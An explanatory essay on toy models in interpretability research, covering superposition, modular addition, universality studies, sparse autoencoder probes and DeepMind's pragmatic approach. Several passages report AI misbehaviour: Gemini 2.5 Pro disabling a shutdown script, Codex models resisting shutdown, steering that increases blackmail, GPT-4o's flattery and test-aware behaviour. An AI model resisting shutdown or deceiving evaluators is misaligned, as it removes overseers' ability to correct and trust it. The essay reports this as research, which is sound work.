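# Toy models in interpretability research: sources of hypotheses or sources of evidence?

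## What toy models are and what is in dispute

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. In this field, a toy model is a network that researchers have built or trained to be simple enough that they can examine its computation completely, or nearly so. Most people who study toy models hope to learn about far larger networks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, but they disagree about how much anyone can learn that way.

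A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets the parameters through many small corrections that each improve the output slightly, and they stay fixed afterward. The intermediate results of the calculation, called activations, differ for every input. Anyone who has the network's files can read every parameter and activation. Networks are still hard to understand because, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability tries to use these numbers to work out what a model has learned. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

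Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer usually has two parts. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector, so after two layers a token's vector is h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂, where h₀ is the starting vector and a and m are the outputs of each layer's attention heads and MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and because it is a sum, they can study what each part contributed. The model computes a score for every possible next token from the final vector.

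Researchers look inside networks for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The stronger the property, the further the activations lie along that direction. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one circuit, for example, an induction head and another attention head together continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

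Features are hard to find because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to express the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

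An explanation built from such pieces may predict the model's output perfectly while describing a different computation that gives the same output. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the model actually performs. Researchers would like to check it against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of that computation, but hardly anyone has this for a large language model. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) gives the usual reason for studying small networks instead, which is that the complexity of pretrained models often obscures the minimal mechanism a task requires.

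### Four things called "toy"

The term "toy model" covers networks that have little in common. The simplest are abstract networks that process artificial inputs and have no task in the ordinary sense. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained one to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, to see whether superposition would occur. The whole network has ten weights and five biases. The features are random numbers that stand for nothing, and the researchers chose how often each would appear and how much it would matter.

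Small networks trained on an algorithmic task are more complex toy models, because they have to find a procedure that nobody gave them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113 (so 100 plus 20 makes 7). The transformer has vectors with 128 entries, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, for a total of about 227,000 parameters. The researchers found that it turns each number into positions on a circle at five frequencies, adds the angles, and reads the answer from the result. Deleting these five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved performance.

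Both of these are synthetic settings, in which researchers make the data or the task according to known rules. A tiny language model instead learns from real text, as large models do, but is far smaller than any model in use. Such models range from a single layer to about the size of GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a method for splitting a model's parameters into simple working pieces and tests it on a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Nobody wrote the rules of the text this model learned from, so there is no known right answer to check the results against.

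The last kind, the model organism, borrows its name from biology, where it refers to species such as fruit flies and mice. It is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known trait, such as a hidden goal, so that they can test methods on it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines 80 organisms built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model from Google. Each follows a secret rule when it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a certain car. Strictly, a model organism is not a toy model, because no one can examine its computation completely. Researchers know the ground truth only for the planted trait, and they understand the rest of the two-billion-parameter model no better than before. People group model organisms with toy models because both are artificial.

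A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't disclose model sizes, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI has said that Kimi K3.1 Pro has three trillion parameters, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company describes the model's performance as comparable to that of the leading closed models on several benchmarks.

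| Kind | Example | Parameters | Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract network, artificial inputs | Five features in two dimensions | 15 | 200 billion |
| Small network, algorithmic task | Addition modulo 113 | about 227,000 | 13 million |
| Tiny language model | Goodfire's four-layer model | 67 million | 45,000 |
| Model organism | gemma-2-2b-it with a secret rule | over 2 billion | over 1,000 |

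The difference in what the models do is probably more important than the difference in these counts. An addition network only adds, following rules that a person can state in a sentence. A frontier model does thousands of things at once, reasons at length in writing before it answers, and acts through software tools. Some of what researchers most want to explain occurs only in frontier models.

### Suggesting a claim and supporting it

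Since Hans Reichenbach introduced the terms in 1938, philosophers of science have distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which others work out whether to believe it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure during a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accepted the structure because it accounted for the compounds that benzene forms, not because of his daydream.

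In interpretability, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separating the step of forming a hypothesis about what part of a network does from the step of validating it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) extends this caution to scientists who study a model to learn about another subject, such as biology. It argues that a mechanism found in the model should generate hypotheses for testing but cannot replace independent validation in that field.

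Hypothesis generation means producing a claim worth testing without yet giving a reason to believe it. Confirmation means raising a claim's probability by any amount, and it does not require proof. The Bayes factor measures how strongly an observation confirms a claim. It is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A factor of 1, which is presumably about what Kekulé's daydream had, leaves the claim's probability unchanged. A factor of 3 raises it from 50% to 75%.

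The addition network shows why toy models make this hard. Nanda and colleagues' deletions are excellent evidence about the network they studied. But suppose someone proposes that large language models also add by rotating around circles. The large model is then the target model, the one the conclusion is about, and nobody has yet experimented on it. The toy model may have only suggested the hypothesis, or it may also have made the hypothesis more likely. One reason to count it as evidence is that the same kind of training shaped both models, and they are built from the same kinds of parts. But the toy model was trained only to add, and a mechanism that suits it may not develop in a model that must also write poetry. Much of the disagreement about toy models is over how to weigh these two facts.

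### What toy models are for

Toy models have three uses, and an objection to one may not apply to the others. The most modest use is to suggest claims about large models. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described this as their purpose in 2021. They were looking for simple patterns in small transformers that they could then apply to larger ones, and they left that step to a later paper.

A more ambitious use of toy models is to support claims about real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* falls somewhere between suggesting such claims and supporting them. Elhage and colleagues say that their demonstration suggests superposition "may also occur in practice", which implies that it is at least slight evidence. About a page later, though, they call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Treating a toy model as stronger evidence requires a reason to expect transfer, meaning that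 a mechanism or method found in one model holds or works in another. The usual reason given is universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits.

Some evidence for universality comes from *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), which follows a simple type of attention head through the training of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The heads developed on a strikingly consistent schedule across training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and the schedules of the different sizes were highly correlated. This is encouraging, but the sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, a factor of about thirty, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 7,000 times as large as the largest of them.

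Researchers also use toy models to test methods. If they know what is inside a network, they can check whether a tool finds it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers a five-layer model trained on simple children's stories as a test bed, but notes that a model of that size cannot represent features for abstract reasoning or world knowledge, so testing a tool on it cannot show whether the tool would find them.

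Testing looks like the safest of the three uses, since it doesn't require claiming that the large model contains the same mechanism. It still requires an inference from one system to another, as Wang and colleagues show. They tested the logit lens, a tool that reads a model's intermediate activations as though they were its final output, on a suite of 19 organisms built on a one-billion-parameter model. The tool exposed the planted quirk more readily in organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So the training that plants a trait can also damage the model, and a tool that fails on a damaged organism might have worked on an undamaged one.

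### Two disputes

People who argue about toy models usually disagree about two things. The first is whether a toy result can raise the probability of a claim about a frontier model or can only suggest the claim. The second is how much effort toy work deserves, given that researchers and time are limited. The two are easy to confuse, because a person who thinks that toy models show nothing about large models has an obvious reason to put the effort elsewhere.

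Whether toy results are evidence and whether they are worth pursuing are separate questions. A researcher may accept that toy results are evidence and still think a year would be better spent on the large model itself. Another may think that toy results prove nothing about frontier models and still want more of them, perhaps because good hypotheses are scarce, or because a field that cannot explain a tiny network is unlikely to explain a huge one. The latter reason is behind AlgZoo, a collection of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center has published as a challenge to interpretability researchers.

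Actual positions tend to be mixtures. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* leaves toy models, tiny language models and model organisms off its list of good places to begin open-ended exploration, because it is too easy to study quirks in them that will not generalise. This uses a concern about evidence to decide where researchers should put their effort. Yet the same document recommends testing methods by trying to extract a hidden goal from a model organism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, supports the ambitious programme of seeking deep causal theories of how models work, but wants researchers to pursue it in problems that really matter and not only in toy problems chosen to illustrate a method. This objection is about the choice of problem, and someone could make it while accepting all the published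 results from toy models.

The disagreement took about four years to emerge. In December 2021 Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analysed transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, when GPT-3 had 96 layers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website where that group publishes, lists a paper on induction heads for March 2022, the superposition paper for September 2022, and for October 2023 a sparse autoencoder that extracted interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. By mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, and starting small seemed to have paid off. Researchers then began to doubt how useful the features were. At the beginning of December 2025 Nanda, the second author of the 2021 paper and first author of the one on modular addition, announced a change of direction in *Our Pivot To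 Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The Google DeepMind team was giving up complete reverse engineering as its goal and would turn to work that it could check on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models chosen to show progress towards the real goal. Leo Gao argued the opposite case that same year, for complete causal understanding even at great expense.

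## The view that toy models should only suggest hypotheses

The models that many safety researchers most want to understand do not exist yet, so every experiment anyone can run now is on a stand-in. Google DeepMind's interpretability team treats even current models as stand-ins. It wants its work to help when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and expects AGI systems to differ from today's in many ways. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it argues that most insights into a model far from future systems are not directly useful, and mainly help to show which methods of investigation work.

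If that is true of today's large models, it is even more true of toy models. A frontier model at least reasons in writing and uses tools, as its successors presumably will. Anyone who draws conclusions about future AI systems from a network that adds two numbers has to extrapolate twice, first from the toy to today's large models and then from those models to future ones. An experiment on a large model can show whether the first extrapolation holds, but once someone has run that experiment, the toy result adds little.

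An example with invented numbers illustrates why. Suppose a claim about a large model starts at 20% probability, and a toy result with a Bayes factor of 1.5 raises it to 27%. A direct experiment on the large model with a Bayes factor of 20 would raise it to 83% without the toy result, or to 88% with it. The toy model is useful here mainly because it suggested which experiment to run. DeepMind's team does not do this arithmetic, but its advice makes most sense if one expects numbers roughly like these.

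### Where to start exploring

The advice about toys comes in a passage on exploratory projects, in which researchers follow their curiosity without a fixed question. DeepMind recommends starting these projects in a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that looks worthwhile from several points of view, usually because it resembles important aspects of future systems and is likely to yield interesting findings. One example is the computation of reasoning models, where standard tools often break because the model generates its words partly at random and then processes them as input. Others are deception in deployed models, whether models have goals or beliefs, and what a model learns during fine-tuning.

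The team left all four kinds of "toy" off the list because it worried about quirks that will not generalise. Such quirks are a bigger problem for exploration than for other research. Someone with a definite question can say in advance which answer would matter elsewhere, but an explorer studies whatever turns up, and in an artificial network much of that comes from how someone built it. For example, a person who has studied only the modular addition network cannot tell whether its circles reflect something about transformers or about remainders, which repeat in a cycle like the hours on a clock.

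Nanda, who leads the team, had this worry long before the pivot. In an early interview, Nanda described people, often drawn to AI safety by theoretical arguments, who play with toy models and form elegant hypotheses about real ones. Some write detailed research proposals that never include checking a real language model. Nanda called this a crucial mistake, because real models are messy. Nanda had worked with toy models, leading the work on modular addition, and recommended algorithmic tasks for practice because a known right answer makes it easier to check an explanation.

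### Guarding against self-deception

The DeepMind team thinks researchers can very easily fool themselves, and the rest of its method is meant to prevent this. The main safeguard is the proxy task. A researcher first picks a real goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they notice a test. Nobody can measure success on future models, so the researcher finds a current model that behaves this way and tries to stop it, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A proxy task is good if success at it would change the researcher's mind about whether the goal was closer.

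A proxy task can also test a prediction. For example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, then removing that direction should make the model answer harmful ones. DeepMind wants researchers to be able to state such results without interpretability jargon. Finding an SAE feature that seems to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than finding that a vector built from test-related prompts makes a model blackmail people more often. After weeks of studying features, a researcher can probably find one that seems to fit, but the rate of blackmail does not depend on how anyone interprets a feature.

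The team, which thinks AGI may be only a few years away, sets a time limit on curiosity-driven work and aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that their findings help with, which they may choose after the fact. If they cannot find one, they should move on or extend the project once, with another fixed limit. This keeps them from continuing a project because each week turns up just enough to justify another. Toy models seem especially likely to lead to such projects, since researchers can nearly always find one more detail in a network they can examine completely.

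One project the team supervised shows how exploration can end in a test. Two researchers compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that their predictions differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait". They guessed that the base model could already go back and reconsider, but didn't do so at the right points. So they had the base model generate the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

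Other good researchers are more relaxed about deadlines. DeepMind describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that started from the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character. DeepMind says the project might have made no progress if they had insisted on proxy tasks from the beginning. It attributes the success partly to Lindsey's good taste in problems and partly to early access to new frontier models, where so much is unexplored that open-ended work is likely to find something. The second explanation is another argument about which setting to study, and it does not support open-ended work on toy models.

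The last safeguard is a preference for simple methods, which keeps researchers from crediting an elaborate technique with something they could have done without it. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it saw a notice that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. Before trying more elaborate methods, the DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When they told it that shutdown did, it always complied, and they investigated no further. The explanation may not apply to every model, because another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even after that instruction.

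### What the team learned from sparse autoencoders

The DeepMind team's main evidence for all this is its own experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE that uses fewer features at a time usually reproduces a model's activations less accurately, so in 2024 researchers compared designs by how much error each one left at a given number of active features. The team spent much of the year on such work, but nobody could say how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team now thinks that in the six months after Anthropic's one-layer result of October 2023, it learned little about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable, though it did learn that the technique still worked on very large models.

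The team learned more when it tried to use SAEs to improve linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that makes a yes-or-no prediction from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Because it can draw on all of the activations, it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected a probe restricted to a few interpretable SAE features to avoid those patterns and therefore work better on unfamiliar inputs.

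Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of the DeepMind team reported on this test in 2025. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters, to detect users' harmful intentions. The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules. The 3,850 unfamiliar examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of these examples looked harmful but asked for something innocent, such as repeating a nasty request in capital letters.

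The researchers scored each probe by the probability that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

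Part of the trouble was that the SAEs discarded information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, the probe's performance dropped by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets, so their findings depend less on an unlucky choice of task than the harmful-intent result does. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary probe-training methods did best on validation data, then checked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final results. With plenty of data, SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 datasets, and overall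 performance fell slightly. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes on eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as prompts translated into another language or with cartoon characters replacing historical figures.

Work on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model, had a similar result. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested two small Gemma models on questions about hazardous biology. One feature responded to text about natural selection and adaptation. Setting it to zero changed nothing, but forcing it to around −20 made the model switch from the right answer to a wrong one on a related question, with more than 99% confidence and very little damage elsewhere. Removing more knowledge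 required several features at once. The SAE method then matched an existing fine-tuning technique at making the model fail the biology questions, but it did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as geography. It seemed to do less harm to the prediction of ordinary web text.

These three studies are less independent than they look, because Arthur Conmy, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda each worked on two of them. But these researchers had put a lot of work into SAEs and had good reason to hope for better results.

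SAEs did help researchers find things they hadn't expected. Nanda says they are useful when researchers don't know what is happening and want ideas, but do worse than simple tools when the concept to look for is already known. DeepMind's examples include features that indicate whether a model has information about a person or thing. Strengthening those features could make the model output made-up facts, or respond that it didn't know the answer to an easy question. Smith and colleagues also found a feature for question marks that separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Even here the advantage of SAEs may be small, since Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in data with ordinary probes.

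Smith and colleagues say that no single failure is strong evidence against SAEs. They note that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and they are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should have outperformed simpler methods. They were persuaded by how much trouble people have had finding tasks where SAEs beat those methods, which they would not expect if SAEs were a great advance. There is at least one possible exception, the detection of personal information, although DeepMind notes that the SAE did worse there too when the data were only in English. For these reasons the team moved most of its effort elsewhere, and it speculated that the field as a whole had over-invested in SAEs.

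### Bad metrics or bad models?

None of the models in these experiments was a toy. Gemma 2 9B is a chat model with billions of parameters, and Farrell and colleagues used two smaller models from the same family. So the SAE work cannot show directly that findings from toy models fail to generalise. An obvious reply to DeepMind is that the team used the wrong measure of progress, which would have misled them on a model of any size.

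This objection is mostly right. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves point out that researchers adopted measures such as reconstruction error because they were easy to optimise, and that these measures do not necessarily track understanding. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same research, repeats the warning.

The SAE story is an awkward argument against toy models, because the clearest demonstration of what went wrong comes from artificial data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test on synthetic data for which the researchers knew all the true features. Three of the four leading SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Nobody could have run this test on a large language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. A similar check in early 2024 might have saved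 some of the effort that DeepMind regrets.

One response is to keep going with better metrics. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) takes this approach and suggests that researchers could arrive at an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, by designing good measures of interpretability and working to improve them. DeepMind would rather judge even ambitious work by what it lets people do.

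Proxy tasks can have the same problem. DeepMind points out that a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" would do very well on a poor benchmark but miss real strategic deception. In the team's favourite example, researchers search for a hidden goal that others have planted in a model. This task has a related flaw, because the searchers had a dataset that included some of the suspicious documents used to plant the goal, so part of the task amounted to a clever text search.

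The SAE story does support demanding an outside check. Researchers usually judge work on a toy model by how completely they can explain the toy. Completeness is satisfying and fairly easy to measure, as reconstruction error was for SAEs, but in both cases nobody knows how much improving the measure adds to our understanding of a frontier model. This is a reason to require people who work on toy models to say what their results predict about larger models, but not much of a reason to avoid toy models.

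### How strict the view is

DeepMind's actual position is close to that. In its document on choosing projects, the team writes that there can be great projects on toy models, and asks only that they have a more convincing goal and proxy task than other work. The team also concedes that undirected basic science may produce the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. For readers who expect future AI to be very different from today's, the team suggests prioritizing topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures, such as superposition, which Elhage and colleagues studied in a network with 15 parameters.

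The model organisms in DeepMind's proxy tasks also fit this reading. Researchers who explore a model organism may discover only side effects of the training that produced it. This is less of a problem when they use one to test whether a tool finds the planted trait, because the test can still work if the rest of the model is fairly strange.

Christopher Potts wants researchers to work on problems that matter, and he worries more about whether interpretability is useful than about evidence. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of GPT-4o, which was at one point extremely flattering to its users. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible for the flattery. Potts sees this as a missed opportunity to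 show that interpretability is useful.

DeepMind's position has changed little in 2026. MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, still describes Nanda's approach as starting from what AGI will require and working back to problems that people can study on today's models. Others have been less enthusiastic. The blogger Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric, and that the pragmatic programme is broken because it does neither. In November Barez and colleagues listed pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches to the field, none of them best for every purpose.

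Hardly anyone seems to hold the stricter view that toy results never count as evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* comes closest in its wording, but it is about what models can teach scientists about other fields, and it does not call a model's mechanism worthless as evidence. The strict view would also be hard to defend, because it requires a Bayes factor of exactly 1, meaning that a mechanism would be just as likely to appear in the toy model whether or not the large model had it. That would be a strange coincidence for two transformers that had the same kind of training. A sceptic can reasonably say that the factor is close to 1, or that nobody knows what it is.

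## The view that toy results are evidence about large models

People who count toy results as evidence think the Bayes factor is often large enough to matter. Their argument starts from what small and large models have in common.

What a network learns depends largely on its architecture, its training method and its objective, the score that training tries to improve. Small and large language models are similar in all three, since both are transformers that begin by learning to predict the next token. If a mechanism turns up in nearly every small model that researchers train, something those models have in common probably produces it, because an accident of one training run would not keep recurring. Large models share most of those common features, so they probably have the mechanism too.

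The weak point is that small models may share a result because they are small. A network with few neurons may learn a compact solution that a larger one doesn't need. Researchers can rule this out by training larger networks, but not by training more of the same size.

The argument also supports results from tiny language models more than results from other toys, because a tiny language model has the same architecture, training method and objective as a large one. The modular addition network is a transformer with a different objective, and the network that compresses five features into two dimensions isn't a transformer. But tiny language models are the toys that researchers understand least completely.

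Another argument is that toy models allow controlled experiments. Researchers can change one condition, retrain the network and see whether the mechanism still appears. Doing this many times with a frontier model would be far too expensive. The essay *The Pea, the Mouse and the LLM* compares toy models to laboratory mice and to the peas from which Gregor Mendel worked out rules of inheritance. According to the essay, many treatments that work in mice fail in people, but mice are still indispensable because scientists can run controlled experiments on them.

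Controlling how a toy model is built can reveal a general rule about when a mechanism appears. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found such a rule for the number of frequencies that an addition network uses. The simplest networks use every available frequency, which is about half the modulus. Adding a second hidden layer, or letting training adjust the vectors that represent the input numbers, reduces this to a number that grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Language models have many layers and adjustable input vectors, so this comparison between networks suggests, as a study of one network could not, that any similar mechanism in them would use relatively few frequencies.

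### Universality in small networks

The universality hypothesis got its current form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image-recognition networks by a group then at OpenAI. They called it one of three speculative claims and described their evidence for it as anecdotal. They had seen neurons that detect curves and neurons that detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns in four networks with different designs. They also warned that neurons in two networks can respond to mostly the same images without detecting the same thing. For example, a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would often respond together.

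Olah and colleagues thought that what kind of research made sense would depend on how far universality held. If it were true in its strongest form, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to focus on a few especially important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argue in *A Toy Model of Universality* that if universality holds, what researchers learn from small models will transfer to the models people use. If it doesn't, they argue, researchers should put more work into automated tools that can interpret large models directly.

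They tested the hypothesis on networks that combine operations. In one task, the operations are shuffles of five cards. Shuffling the cards in one fixed way and then in another has the same effect as some third shuffle, and there are 120 possible shuffles. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify the third. They used seven systems of this kind, which mathematicians call groups, including addition modulo 113. They trained transformers and simpler networks with one hidden layer, four times on each group, and ran the five-card task 50 times with different random starting points.

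Chughtai and colleagues concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm, which turns each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers), multiplies the two matrices and reads the answer from the product. But several families of matrices work for any one group, and networks that differed only in their starting point learned different families, and different numbers of them. They took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, in which they share particular features and circuits. The researchers did not test whether the result applied to larger models.

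Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) then studied the same networks on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. They saw no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case of tracking whether a shuffle is even or odd. They found neurons that sort shuffles into sets called cosets, such as all the shuffles that send the first card to fifth place. Each neuron helps to rule out one set, and together they leave only the right answer. When the researchers removed the few neurons that did not clearly work this way, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. Most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset algorithm equally well, and they could not replicate the rest.

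Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, combined the two explanations and tested them more strictly. They turned each explanation into a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, faster than trying every input. On 100 networks trained on the five-card task, the coset explanation gave no useful guarantees. The combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, and the researchers say they understand only about half of the networks. They also repeated the coset researchers' experiments on a network they knew did not fit the coset explanation and got results in the same direction, so such experiments can seem to support a wrong explanation.

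This disagreement makes it harder to count how often a mechanism recurs. The first group argued for weak universality on the grounds that every network used one algorithm, but the networks probably do not use it in the form the group described. If experts can disagree about a network with one hidden layer, a claim that two language models share a mechanism needs a lot of support.

The later work also made the networks' solutions look less arbitrary. Wu and colleagues explain why the five-card networks use one family of four-by-four matrices more often than another of the same size. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons with the more common family and 100 with the other. Toy models can provide this kind of general rule, although a larger network with spare neurons might not follow it.

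McCracken and colleagues similarly unified results on modular addition, where researchers had found two different-looking circuits, sometimes inside the same network. They show that both circuits carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together single it out. Cosets are a special case of these sets, so the same description also covers the card shuffles. Universality therefore looks much more plausible when circuits are described more abstractly, but it is also easier to achieve at that level, because a sufficiently vague description fits every network and predicts nothing about any of them. This description does predict logarithmic growth in frequencies, and that prediction held across architectures.

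### Language models of several sizes

The networks in the work on groups were not trained to predict text and had at most four layers. Researchers have mostly used Pythia to compare language models of different sizes, because its developers released models of many sizes with snapshots from throughout training.

Before anyone can test whether two language models share a mechanism, they have to decide what would count as sharing it. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott lists five ways in which mechanisms can correspond:

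- **Function:** they do the same job.
- **Development:** they appear at about the same point in training.
- **Position:** they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
- **Relation:** they connect to other parts of the model in the same way.
- **Configuration:** their parameters or activations have a similar geometry.

In Trott's view, probably only the first is necessary, but agreement on the others strengthens the case that two mechanisms are the same.

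Trott's Pythia experiment compared when and where heads that attend to the previous token form, in nine training runs at each of four model sizes. Trott measured every head at 16 points in training, using ten short stories as input. At all four sizes the heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The average correlation between two runs' schedules was 0.99 when the models were the same size and 0.95 when they were not. Position was much less consistent. In the smallest model the heads formed in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others, and positions matched even less between models of different sizes. So a researcher could use a small model to predict when these heads will form in a larger one, but not where. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test their function.

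Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, did test function in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The models' main task was to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". To find the circuit responsible, the researchers replaced activations elsewhere in the model with activations from a sentence in which Mary gives the drink. They kept the smallest circuit they could find that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, and repeated the search at many points in training.

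The heads that copy the correct name appeared at similar times in models of different sizes, after two to eight billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one of these heads began copying names at about four billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion, but the model went on doing the task as well as before. The algorithm stayed the same when individual heads changed. The larger models used much the same algorithm, with small differences such as a type of head that the 160-million-parameter model did not use. This is close to the weak universality of the group networks, since the procedure recurs while the parts vary.

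Results like these support extrapolation better than a result from a single toy, because with only one size nobody can tell which findings depend on the model being small. A claim that holds through several increases in size has passed a new test each time. A series also shows how results change with size. Trott found that larger models developed previous-token attention slightly earlier, and that it rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. It is reasonable to expect that a model bigger than any Trott tested would have the same heads, and that they would be at least as strong.

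But a trend across smaller models may not continue in larger ones. On the task with John and Mary, the models that learned fastest had between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues also measured performance, though not circuits, in models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and these learned at about the same pace as the 160-million-parameter model. A prediction from the smaller models that bigger ones learn this task faster would have been wrong even within the Pythia family.

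### Two findings from 2026

The most thorough test of whether individual heads recur is less encouraging. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of small GPT-style models, most of them 50 times from different random starting points. They matched each head to the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention pattern, and scored the similarity from 0 to 1. In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers diverged more in deeper models, and longer prompts lowered the scores.

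This trend weakens the case for extrapolating from small models. Frontier models are presumably much deeper than these, so many of their middle heads may have no close counterpart in a small model. However, Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, to which all the heads contribute, was considerably more stable than the heads. Heads also matched much better when they trained the models with a form of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. Some of the instability therefore comes from a training choice, and they could discover this only because their models were small enough to retrain.

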